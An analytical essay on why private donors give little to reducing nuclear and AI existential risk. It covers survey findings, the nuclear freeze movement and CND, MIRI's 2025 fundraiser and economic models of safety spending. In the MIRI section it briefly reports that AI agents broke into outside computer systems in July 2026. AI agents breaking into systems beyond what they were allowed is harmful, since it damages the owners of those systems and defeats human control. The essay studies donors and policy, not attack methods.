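Elga and his co-authors gave similar problems, with three dangers and an imaginary $100 million, to Americans playing the director of an organisation that works on existential risk. The 2,072 people in the analysis, all of whom had passed an attention check, tended to spread the money too evenly. They sensibly gave more to dangers that money could reduce, but not enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. In the example, people would probably put too much into B. Neither describing the problem in terms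 of survival instead of disaster nor showing by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival made much difference.

This mistake matters much less when the dangers are small. If AI had a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity and nuclear war a 1 percent chance, the chance of surviving both would be about 94 percent. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would raise that chance by 0.99 points, and cutting the nuclear risk by one point would raise it by 0.95, so a donor who ignored the difference would lose almost nothing.

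The mistake cannot explain why these causes get so little support either, because someone who liked to spread money evenly would give some to nuclear weapons and some to AI risk. The participants also knew that their task was to prevent extinction, whereas an ordinary donor has to decide whether to support that aim at all.

### Why only nuclear weapons?

Feeling and personal connection can explain why people warmly support donations to cancer research and mental health, and why support is lukewarm for AI risk and nuclear weapons, where a charity has no present patients to help. But they don't easily explain why Pulse shows a large gap between perceived importance and support for donations only for nuclear weapons, since AI risk, existential risk in general and pandemic preparedness are also mostly about future victims.

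Pandemics are especially hard for this view to explain. Many Americans lost someone to Covid-19, so personal connection should have raised support for pandemic preparedness above what its importance would suggest, but it does not seem to have done so. Perhaps people connect those deaths with the last pandemic and not with preparing for the next one. If so, having known a victim is not enough, and a donor would also need to see how the gift helps someone like that victim.

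This view can explain the nuclear gap only if the lack of a visible beneficiary lowers support for donations without lowering how important people think the issue is. That is plausible, because fear and sympathy are different feelings. Nuclear war is easy to picture as a threat, which could make the issue seem important, but it is hard to picture anyone a donation would help. A lack of sympathy might then limit support for donations, however important people think the problem is.

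The view that people doubt private gifts could be defended with the same kind of ceiling, and the Pulse averages fit both explanations equally well. To separate sympathy from doubt, Rethink Priorities could ask about donations to prevent cancer alongside donations to treat it. Both concern a disease that donors know well, but only treatment has visible beneficiaries. If people rated the two as equally important and equally likely to benefit from donations, but supported prevention less, that would be good evidence that visibility matters in its own right.

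A survey could also ask each respondent to rate a cause's importance, their support for donations to it, and their sympathy for those it would help, and to say whether they know anyone affected. If sympathy drives donation support more than importance does, it should predict support even among people who rate a cause equally important, and nuclear weapons should stop being an exception once the analysis accounts for sympathy. People might report sympathy to justify support they had already expressed, so an experiment in which half the respondents read about someone who fell ill from nuclear test fallout would be more convincing. But given the failed replications, one short story might have little effect even if years of personal connection have a large one.

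A simpler experiment could build on Berman's comparison of donors and presidents. Half the respondents could rate donations as in Pulse, while the other half rated them as if directing a foundation that must spend its money where it would do the most good. If people are lukewarm because they treat charity as a matter of taste, support for nuclear donations should rise in the second group towards the 1.9 expected from the cause's importance. If it stayed near 1.1, doubt about what the money could achieve would be the likelier explanation.

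## When ordinary people have given against nuclear and AI risk

In 1984, two of the largest antinuclear groups in the United States and Britain had about 100,000 members each. Joining such a group usually meant paying something, so these people had given money, whereas respondents to Pulse only rated such donations. Far fewer people have given money to reduce AI risk, though some of them have given a great deal.

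### A demand that towns could vote on

In 1979, the American defence analyst Randall Forsberg began circulating a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It urged the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, quotes Forsberg's view that people warned about the danger should also be offered a concrete first step, "giving them hope, giving them something to work for". Fiske's review found that most Americans lacked this hope, since they did not expect ordinary citizens to prevent a war.

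Supporters set up the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign in 1980 and took the freeze proposal to town meetings, councils and ballots. Fifty-nine Massachusetts towns backed it that November, according to the International Disarmament Institute. By the end of 1982, 446 New England town meetings, 275 city governments, 12 state legislatures and the voters of eight states had backed it. These votes could not stop warhead production, but they gave supporters a result in their own town within months.

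Americans' opinions about nuclear weapons hardly changed between the Second World War and the end of the 1980s, according to polling research that Kemper cites, so the campaign did not depend on a change of opinion. More than 80 percent wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, and about as many opposed disarmament by the United States alone. A mutual freeze suited both opinions, and Kemper concludes that the campaign grew by turning fears people already had into one demand. If that is right, the lukewarm ratings in Pulse may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a particular proposal, because respondents rated donations against nuclear weapons as a general cause.

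The freeze also shows that many more people will sign a petition than pay. Organisers in California collected over 700,000 valid signatures in a few months, and between 750,000 and a million people attended a disarmament rally in New York in June 1982. Membership of SANE, the main membership group, peaked at 100,000 in 1984, according to EBSCO. SANE merged with the Freeze Campaign in 1987, and the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* gives the combined group 170,000 members and more than 240 local groups. It was the largest peace organisation in American history, and about one American adult in 1,000 was a member.

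Rich donors and foundations helped from the start. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant* reports that the Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million building up antinuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. In California, the millionaire Harold Willens brought the freeze campaign money and press attention, but some activists resented his attempts to drop its wider aims, such as moving military spending to civilian needs. Even so, Clotfelter's *Disarmament Movements in the United States* describes the movements of these years as short of money and led largely by volunteers. The Freeze Campaign's financial reports, held in the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Records, 1980-1988*, may show how much of its income came from small gifts.

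### Asking by post and over supper

Much of the money from small donors came by mail. Washington Monthly described this process at two political action committees (groups that raise money for election campaigns) connected with Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who supported the freeze. A consulting firm borrowed a mailing list and wrote to some of the people on it. If enough of them sent money, the firm wrote to the rest. Each new donor joined the committee's "house list" of people it could ask again. About 50,000 people gave the two committees $1.7 million over four years, an average of $34 each, or roughly $100 in today's money.

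The freeze faded as a political issue in mid-1983, but the committees went on raising money. This is fairly good evidence that being asked makes people more likely to give, even when there is less in the news to prompt them. It is weaker evidence about the general public, because the people on borrowed lists had presumably already shown some interest in politics or charity.

The committees also gave people reason to be wary of such appeals. Washington Monthly reported that one of them, the U.S. Committee Against Nuclear War, passed on only 3 percent of its receipts to candidates in the 1983–84 election cycle. In the next cycle, it had raised $270,000 and spent $250 by the time the article appeared. A nuclear campaign is harder for donors to judge than a food bank, where they would soon notice if no food appeared, so they need journalists or auditors to tell them whether the organisation is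 any good.

Local groups could ask for donations in person. When SANE and the Freeze Campaign merged, 600 people paid $20 each to eat supper on the Santa Monica pier and listen to speakers, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Forces Pick Up From Point Zero*, the local group raised more than $10,000 and signed up 78 volunteers for a protest at the Nevada test site. The guests got a meal and an evening with people who agreed with them, so their $20 was only partly a donation. But a cause without visible beneficiaries may need to offer donors something like this in return, and a group with members nearby can do it cheaply.

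### Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament

The British movement grew even faster. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) rose from around 4,500 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1984, according to The Independent. NATO had decided to base American cruise missiles in Britain, and in an April 1980 poll more than 40 percent of people thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years. CND's own history quotes Bruce Kent, one of its leaders, on the letters, callers and membership applications that filled its two small offices in 1980. Many of these people evidently contacted CND without being asked.

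Americans had responded much less actively to *The Day After* than people in Britain did to the missiles, probably because a television film gives people nothing in particular to oppose. The missiles were a government decision with a set date and place, and CND had existed since the 1950s, so worried people already had an organisation to support. They were also afraid for themselves and their families, so some of what they paid was closer to self-defence than to charity. This makes CND an imperfect guide to how people respond when asked to help strangers.

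CND's membership fell from a peak of 110,000 in 1983 to 32,000 by the mid-2000s, according to The Independent's *CND membership booms after nuclear U-turn*. The decline began when the superpowers started disarmament talks. Relief is the obvious explanation, but members may also have lost hope of winning, since in the same years the Labour Party was abandoning the policy of British disarmament that CND had helped it to adopt.

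Two later recoveries at CND suggest that politics matters as much as fear. In 2006, the government was planning to replace its Trident nuclear missiles, and in May Tony Blair announced that nuclear power was back on the agenda. CND then recruited new members at four times the previous rate, and it decided to increase its staff and campaigning budget by half. About a decade later, it gained hundreds of members a month while Jeremy Corbyn, a long-standing supporter, ran for the Labour leadership. The first event gave people a decision to influence and the second gave them a politician who might do what CND wanted, but neither made nuclear war noticeably more likely. The numbers come from CND, which had an incentive to publicise them, and a fourfold increase can be small if few people were joining before.

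### After the Cold War

The best record of what happened to American peace groups as fear receded is a pair of surveys by Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*. In 1988, the researchers sent a survey to all 492 groups in a national directory that reported budgets above $30,000, and to a random 5 percent of the other 7,200 or so. They received replies from 411 groups. Four years later, 90 had closed, given up peace work or disappeared without leaving a forwarding address, and 246 of the rest answered a second survey.

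| Median for each type of group | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, larger groups | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Members, smaller groups | 63 | 45 |
| Yearly spending, larger groups | $85,000 | $110,700 |
| Yearly spending, smaller groups | $6,250 | $2,800 |

Inflation accounts for most of the rise in the larger groups' spending, since $85,000 in 1988 was worth about $103,000 in 1992. These groups kept up their budgets with a third fewer members, while the typical small group lost more than half its budget. The true decline was probably steeper, because groups that had closed could not answer the second survey.

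Why the larger groups held up is less clear. Of the larger groups that described their income in 1992, 85 percent received gifts or bequests from individuals and 64 percent received foundation grants, compared with 57 and 16 percent of the smaller groups. These figures count any group that got money from a source, however little, so they do not show where most of the money came from. But they fit the idea that a group with several kinds of donor can survive a loss of public interest better than one that depends on dues and fundraising suppers.

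The surveys covered all kinds of peace groups, some of which had moved on to other subjects. "Eliminating nuclear weapons worldwide" was among the groups' three most common top goals in 1988 but not in 1992. Some donors who still cared about nuclear weapons may therefore have found that their group no longer worked on them. The peace movement was also never large compared with other causes. Colwell and Bond point out that the Sierra Club, one of several big environmental groups, had about 400,000 members in 1988.

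### Who pays for nuclear campaigns now

CND still relies on its supporters, attributing almost all its income to subscriptions and appeals, and it refuses money from any agency of a state with nuclear weapons. CND's *Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2025) gives an income of £1,031,855 for 2024, up from £638,969 the year before. The increase appears to come entirely from legacies, which rose from about £121,000 to £531,000. Income from all other sources fell slightly, from about £518,000 to £501,000, so the increase doesn't appear to reflect a revival.

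CND's subscriptions and regular gifts brought in about £333,000 in 2024, only 1 percent less than in 2023. The war in Ukraine had put nuclear threats back in the news well before then, but the accounts show no sign of a new wave of members. A comparison with the years before the invasion would be a better test. CND's spokesman told The Independent that people who joined in the 1980s had always been the core of the membership. If they are also the people leaving legacies, CND is still receiving money because of a scare that ended nearly 40 years ago, and this source will eventually run out.

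Peace Action, the main American successor to the Freeze Campaign, is smaller than its history would suggest. It was called SANE/FREEZE until 1992. InfluenceWatch's *Peace Action* puts its 2021 revenue at $1,020,919, which appears to exclude the income of its dozens of state and local affiliates. Peace Action is also registered as a lobbying organisation, so donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income, whereas they could deduct a gift to cancer research.

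Washington's research and advocacy groups also appeal to the public but depend more on foundations. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding the field, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stood to lose $335,000 a year, or 28 percent of its budget of about $1.2 million. In *'A big blow'*, its head, Tierney (2021), asked supporters to give more and to recruit their friends. Neither Tierney nor the Arms Control Association, which made a similar appeal, says how much individuals were already giving. CND has declined, but it has never had to send a letter like Tierney's because its thousands of small subscribers do not all leave at once.

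Ploughshares Fund, which started in 1981 to coordinate donations to peace groups, raises larger sums. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the fund's 2014 income of $11 million came from about 2,000 individuals as well as foundations. If individuals gave even half of that, they averaged $2,750 each, well beyond what most households can afford to give.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's appeal

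Donors to work against AI risk also tend to be few and generous. The best recent example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the six charities in Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes's experiment. MIRI (2025) says it mostly did technical research until about 2022 and now tries to warn people about the race to build AI more capable than humans. In December 2025, it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar.

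MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports the results, along with two gifts that arrived soon afterwards.

| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors to the appeal | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's match | $1.6 million | 10% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |

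The 350 people MIRI calls "small donors" gave an average of about $5,150. Only about 50 gave roughly $5,000 or more, so about six in seven gave less than the average, and the largest gifts must account for much of the money. MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors is a little higher. The 350 gave more than Peace Action's entire revenue in 2021, so a cause can evidently raise as much from a few hundred committed people as from a mass membership.

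Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported that its 2015 summer fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, held after chatbots had made AI a common topic, raised nearly three times as much, but the number of donors was only a third higher. The number of people worried about AI had grown by much more than that. The two appeals are not strictly comparable, since MIRI had changed its work and had not asked the public for money since 2019. It may also have lost touch with old supporters. More than half of the 2025 donors (195) were new, and they gave 38 percent of the money.

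Donors gave 71 percent of the money on or after 25 December, and almost a third on the 31st alone. The match expired that night, and MIRI says donors rallied to secure all of it. Its first count of their gifts, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the sum needed. That was far short of the $6 million target, but reaching the target would not have unlocked any more money. The smaller goal, which was within reach and carried a reward, seems to have motivated people more than the larger one. But American charities generally receive many gifts in the last days of December, when donors can still deduct them from that year's taxes, so the match doesn't explain all of the late giving.

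Donors may also have overestimated what the match achieved. If donations had fallen short, the Survival and Flourishing Fund could have spent the unclaimed matching money on other AI work, which already receives most of the fund's money. If it would have done so, the match gave donors more influence over which organisation received the money than over how much went to AI risk.

MIRI's appeal ended more than six months before AI agents broke into outside computer systems in July 2026. Its donors were responding to a danger that was still mostly a prediction, whereas CND's members were responding to cruise missiles that were already on their way. Repeating the appeal in December 2026, with the same match, would give a rough idea of whether the break-ins have affected giving. The number of new donors would be more informative than the total raised, because one rich person could double the total.

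### Platforms that offer every cause

MIRI's donors had to find MIRI themselves, whereas effective-giving platforms recommend charities for several causes and let donors choose among them. Giving What We Can, one of the oldest of these platforms, asks for donations to its Risks and Resilience Fund on a page titled *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*. The fund pools donations and makes grants every three months for work on AI safety, pandemics and nuclear security. Giving What We Can's researchers choose the work with help from specialist grantmakers. The page explains in a sentence or two what the money buys in each area.

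Such platforms are a partial test of the view that people hold back because they do not know where to give. Their visitors can find a vetted fund for catastrophic risks as easily as one for bednets. If ignorance were the only obstacle, catastrophic risks should be much more popular, relative to other causes, on these platforms than among the public. Giving What We Can says its members have given more than $500 million since 2009, but that total covers all causes. Testing this view requires a breakdown between global health, animals and catastrophic risks, preferably by the number of donors to each, because a single large gift could change the shares of the money.

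Self-selection would limit what even perfect figures could show. The more than 12,000 people who have pledged part of their income through Giving What We Can already found its reasoning persuasive, and many came across AI risk through the same books, friends and websites that led them to the pledge. If they gave generously to reduce catastrophic risks, this could simply mean that people who like effective giving also tend to worry about extinction. Readers could infer almost nothing from it about how a typical cancer donor would respond to learning that a fund for these risks exists.

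A small share would be more informative, because these donors know about the fund and are unusually open to the arguments for it. If they still preferred bednets, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason, and doubt about whether the money helps would be a more likely explanation. Even then, some might think AI risk is important but leave it to Moskovitz and other very rich donors, because they think their own few hundred dollars would make more difference elsewhere.

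The platforms' donation data would be least useful for measuring support for work on nuclear weapons. Anyone who gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund supports AI safety, pandemic prevention and nuclear security at once, and the grantmakers decide how to divide the money. Researchers therefore cannot tell from these donations whether the donors wanted to fund nuclear work at all. Combining the causes spares donors a difficult choice, and it may send money to nuclear work that few of them would have picked on its own.

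## Whether these causes are under-funded, and by what standard

Giving What We Can asks donors for money to reduce nuclear and AI risk because it thinks both causes are under-funded. Whether it is right depends on the standard used. Some people call a cause under-funded if it gets less than the public's view of its importance would justify, and others if it gets little relative to the harm it aims to prevent. Economists are more likely to ask what the next dollar would achieve, or what people would pay for the same amount of safety for themselves.

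### Four standards that disagree

Nuclear weapons are the most under-funded cause relative to how important the public thinks they are. Americans rate them nearly as important as cancer research, but philanthropists spend only about $30 million a year on them. AI risk gets more than ten times as much, though Americans rate it lower. However, ratings on a ten-point scale don't show how much money a cause should get.

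In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years and a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. If the war killed 5 billion people and the AI catastrophe killed 8 billion, expected deaths would average 2.5 million a year from nuclear war and 8 million from AI. The expected harm from AI is then about three times as great, but philanthropy spends some 16 times as much on it, so by this standard nuclear weapons are the neglected cause. For a donor who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, AI gets too little, because Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins that future at only 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

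Neither comparison accounts for how much good additional money would do. Suppose floods kill 1,000 people a year and fires kill 100, but another $1 million would save one person from floods or ten from fires. Funding in proportion to expected harm would give floods ten times as much money as fires, but the whole $1 million should go to fires if the goal is to save the most lives with it. Effective givers prefer to judge causes by what additional money would achieve, but this standard is the hardest to apply here because no one knows how much another $1 million would reduce nuclear or AI risk.

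Economists can more easily estimate what people would pay for their own safety. They look at how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs and what people spend on smoke alarms or bike helmets, or they ask people directly. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values safety at $10 million per life, because 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death among them. This figure is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A cause could be well funded compared with other charities and still get far less than this figure would justify, and this may be true of AI safety.

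### Why people pay too little for shared safety

Preventing a nuclear war protects everyone, including people who gave nothing, so economists call it a public good. Each person is then tempted to "free-ride", or leave the paying to others.

Suppose 100,000 people live below an old dam, and each values their own safety at the $10 million rate. Engineers can make a series of repairs for $100,000 each. The first repair lowers every resident's chance of dying by 1 in a million, which is worth $10 to each of them. Later repairs reduce the risk by less.

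| Repair | Worth to each resident | Worth to all residents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Second | $4 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Third | $2 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Fourth | $0.50 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

A resident who thinks only of herself will give a dollar only if it brings her more than a dollar's worth of safety. The first repair is worth $10 to her, and her dollar pays for a hundred-thousandth of it, so it brings her a hundredth of a cent's worth of safety. She therefore keeps the dollar, her neighbours reason the same way, and the dam goes unrepaired.

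The town as a whole should keep making repairs as long as the next one is worth more to all the residents combined (the total marginal benefit) than it costs (the marginal cost). It should therefore make three repairs and skip the fourth. The three repairs would cost each resident $3 and give each of them safety worth $16.

Suppose that the repairs would also protect two later generations of the same size, who would value them equally. The fourth repair is then worth $150,000 in total, and the town should make it. The later generations can't contribute, although the town could borrow and leave them part of the debt. Preventing extinction is a stranger case, because if the effort fails, no later generations will exist to have lost anything. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Anyone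 who accepts that premise will think the best total spending is much higher.

Countries can free-ride too. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. By their cautious figures, it would cost more than it is worth to Americans alone, but it would be worth the money for a group of countries that shared the cost. AI companies face a similar problem. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all slowed down but gains nothing by slowing down alone.

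Free-riding is a good reason to expect too little money for shared safety in general, but it is a poor explanation of why nuclear weapons and AI attract less donor support than cancer research. Cancer research also produces knowledge that benefits people who never paid for it, yet it is very popular with donors. And if people were as selfish as the residents in the example, they would give almost nothing to any large charity, whereas living Americans gave $394 billion in 2025.

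It explains the ratings in Pulse even less well, since those concerned other people's donations, which should delight a true free-rider.

### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley used the value of a statistical life to assess a list of measures the US government could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They judged that the whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or five in nine, so each American's chance of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that prevents an expected 181,500 deaths. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years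 leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

Most of the list is about pandemics. The items for which Shulman and Thornley give costs total about $320 billion, with no more than $10 billion for nuclear risk and $10 billion for AI. The total is therefore little help in judging either cause, but by the same values, a small reduction in risk would justify the spending on each. The $10 billion of nuclear measures would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord is right about the chance of a full-scale war, and the chance is the same in every decade, that is roughly 0.3 percent of the risk. It seems plausible that good policy could do this, though nobody has shown that it would.

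Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that far larger sums are justified for AI alone. In his model, one decision-maker acts for everyone and divides national income between consumption and safety. In the baseline case, he assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could cut this risk by half, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years.

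| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

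Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The optimal amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of the runs, the optimal amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline figure of 15.8 percent of GDP looks much too high under Jones's own assumptions. Spending that much for ten years would total about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million a life. Jones's formula appears to count the whole benefit but only one of the ten years of spending. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best amount to spend would then be 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk were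 10 percent, 8.3 percent if it were 5 percent, and nothing at the baseline risk of 1 percent.

Jones's case for heavy spending therefore seems to require a larger risk than he assumed. Many experts would accept a larger figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although these estimates were not specific to the next ten years. His case also assumes that spending reduces the risk about as well as he supposes, and no one has data on how much of the risk a year's GDP would remove. Gilson's article repeats Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That may be right, but it is not a cautious minimum, because it depends on these assumptions.

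*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) instead calculates what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the danger from AI. In one version, advanced AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and about 25 percent to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent chance 50 years later. These sacrifices are less drastic than they sound, because consumption growing at 30 percent a year would return to its original level about seven years after an 87.5 percent cut.

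The answers depend enormously on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner also calculated the largest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in return for the faster growth. It was 45 percent in the version just described, 0.28 percent if extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, and about 0.001 percent if it loses value faster still. Economists have used people's ordinary choices about risk and saving to estimate how quickly extra consumption loses its value, but it is unclear whether the same number should apply to decisions about human extinction.

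The 87.5 percent is also the price of complete safety, which nobody can provide. It is the most that safety could be worth, and a sensible budget depends on how much danger the money would remove. Growiec and Prettner call current spending on AI safety tiny, citing an estimate of $50 million for 2020. Philanthropic funding has grown about tenfold since then but is still tiny compared with a quarter of the world's consumption.

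### A planner is not a donor

These calculations concern what someone in charge of everyone's money should choose, not what donors would give. A household might gladly pay $1,000 in tax for a programme that cut each member's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, but refuse to give the same $1,000 to a charity, because one household's gift has almost no effect on its own risk. These choices are consistent, so a finding that society should spend billions cannot show that donors are behaving unreasonably.

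People may also have less incentive to pay to prevent extinction as the danger grows. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to save for a future that may never come. The risk of one's own death has a weaker effect, since people with children still have a stake in what happens after they die. This result describes families in a theoretical model, however, and donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute seem to have responded to fear of extinction by giving more.

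### The case against more private money

Governments pay for most of the work that keeps nuclear risk down, including diplomacy, inspections and guarding nuclear material. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has guessed that total spending on reducing the risk is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. If so, philanthropy's $30 million is between 0.3 and 3 percent of the total, and the loss of MacArthur's $15 million or so a year cut the total by 1.5 percent at most, which is too little to make the cause a much better use of donors' money than it was before.

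This objection is strong if donations and government money pay for the same work, but often they don't. Governments are unlikely to pay people to criticise their own nuclear plans, and they can't hold unofficial talks as retired officials can. Philanthropy may provide most of the money for such work, and MacArthur's departure removed about a third of it. A better objection is that a lack of money may not be the obstacle. Shulman and Thornley's nuclear proposals include taking American missiles off high alert and promising to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. A president could do either for very little money, so donors can help only by making the decision more likely.

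Another argument is that nuclear war will almost certainly not end humanity. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, an essay by a contractor for a charity that plans how to feed people after global disasters, puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. The essay multiplies a 1.31 percent yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war by a 4.22 percent chance that the world could then not grow enough food, and by a one-in-a-million chance that such a famine would kill everyone. It then combines the result, about 6 in 10 billion, with a much lower estimate based on deaths in past wars to reach the final figure.

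The essay combines the two figures using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which gives the lower figure a great deal of influence. An ordinary average would be nearly 50 times higher, though still extremely small. The bigger difficulty is that the whole calculation could be wrong. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, works out at about 1 in 100,000 per year. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance that Ord's figure is right would by itself contribute more than 100 times the essay's estimate. The author accepts that such low numbers deserve scepticism, but thinks the history of war supports them.

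Even if the estimate is right, it mainly affects donors whose top priority is preventing extinction. The essay's first two numbers imply about a 1 in 1,800 chance each year of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food. If such a war killed a billion people, the average would be about 550,000 deaths a year. A donor who wants to save people alive today could reasonably find that alarming. The author also thinks people should judge nuclear work by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts these deaths whether or not anyone survives to rebuild.

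Thin evidence about individual grants is a more serious problem for both causes. Giving What We Can, which recommends both, says in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that reducing these risks is the least tractable of its high-priority areas and has a weaker evidence base than the others. It therefore advises donors to give through funds run by specialists. This is sensible for donors who have already chosen the cause, but it does not remove the doubt about whether the grants work. A donor willing to gamble can reply that weak evidence of success does not show that the grants fail, and that some of the money could pay for better evidence.

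Another problem with giving to AI safety is that large funders may already have taken the best opportunities. Shulman and Thornley allowed for up to $1 billion a year of government spending on AI safety and policy. If the projections for 2026 are roughly right, philanthropic spending alone will exceed that this year. If a charity needs $1 million and a large foundation would have supplied all of it, a $100 gift to the charity lets the foundation give it $100 less and spend that money on whatever it funds next. The gift still does some good, but only as much as an extra $100 for the foundation's least promising grant.

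A small donor can avoid this by supporting groups that the large funders overlook or would rather not support. Some critics of AI companies may not want money from people who made their fortunes in technology, and a campaign against a government's policy can hardly rely on that government for funding. AI safety relies mostly on one funder, so a wider base of donors would also protect it from a loss like MacArthur's exit. These are good reasons to want more donors, but they justify more total funding only if the new donors find work worth funding.

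### Ordinary donors, large donors or taxes

Someone can believe that society spends too little on these dangers without believing that households should make up the difference. If a million households each gave $100 a year, they would raise $100 million, more than three times what philanthropy now spends on nuclear issues. But the $310 billion that Jones recommends for AI is almost four-fifths of what living Americans gave to all charities in 2025. If he is right, donations could cover only a small part of the spending needed.

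Taxes deal with free-riding directly, because everyone who benefits has to pay. Shulman and Thornley also think governments can justify these taxes to voters without asking them to care about the distant future. They estimate that 80 percent of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025, so the measures on their list are worth the cost to present Americans alone. They oppose a policy that gives future generations overwhelming weight, since it could mean higher taxes and cuts to Social Security and medical care that voters would never accept. But governments must first agree to spend the money, and they may prefer not to fund people who tell them to stop, because they own the nuclear weapons and want their countries to lead in AI.

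This leaves donors a smaller but useful role. They can fund independent critics, policy research, and projects that mostly benefit people not yet born, such as refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley, who give this example, argue that governments should fund refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay, so additional refuges would need other funding.

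Large donors are better placed than households to fund most work on AI risk and nuclear weapons. They can hire staff to compare projects, commit money for years and survive an expensive failure. Ordinary donors are more useful where an organisation needs independence, or where having thousands of supporters helps persuade politicians. A household with $100 and no special knowledge is probably not making a mistake if it gives to something else and votes for a government that takes these dangers seriously.

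For AI, there is also a case for making the industry pay for safety research. Jones suggests funding it with a tax on the specialised chips used to build AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the same free-riding problem among companies, which probably do too little exploratory research because a safety discovery can help rivals who paid nothing for it. It describes public grants as essential, but suggests that compulsory insurance might also make companies pay for such research jointly.

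*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its systems more capable and making them safer. More power for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from capability research delays both better systems and the point at which customers can use the power that this research no longer needs. If customers could use that power immediately, the developer loses less in the baseline case by taking the extra from customers now. If they could not, capability research should contribute as well. In a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, diverting some of the customers' computing power to safety early on lowers the chance to 51 percent. Gan presents these numbers as results of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts, and they concern resources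 that no charity controls.

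## What outreach could change

Even if governments and companies should pay for most of the work on AI and nuclear risk, some charities need donations from households, either to stay independent or to show politicians that they have public support. These charities should tailor their message to the reasons people are reluctant to give.

| Why people may hold back | What a charity could do | Tests on AI or nuclear giving |
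|---|---|---|
| They don't know where to give | Name a charity and describe its work | Real gifts, but no test that isolates the effect of naming |
| They doubt that a gift can help | Show how a gift leads to a result | None; tested on other causes |
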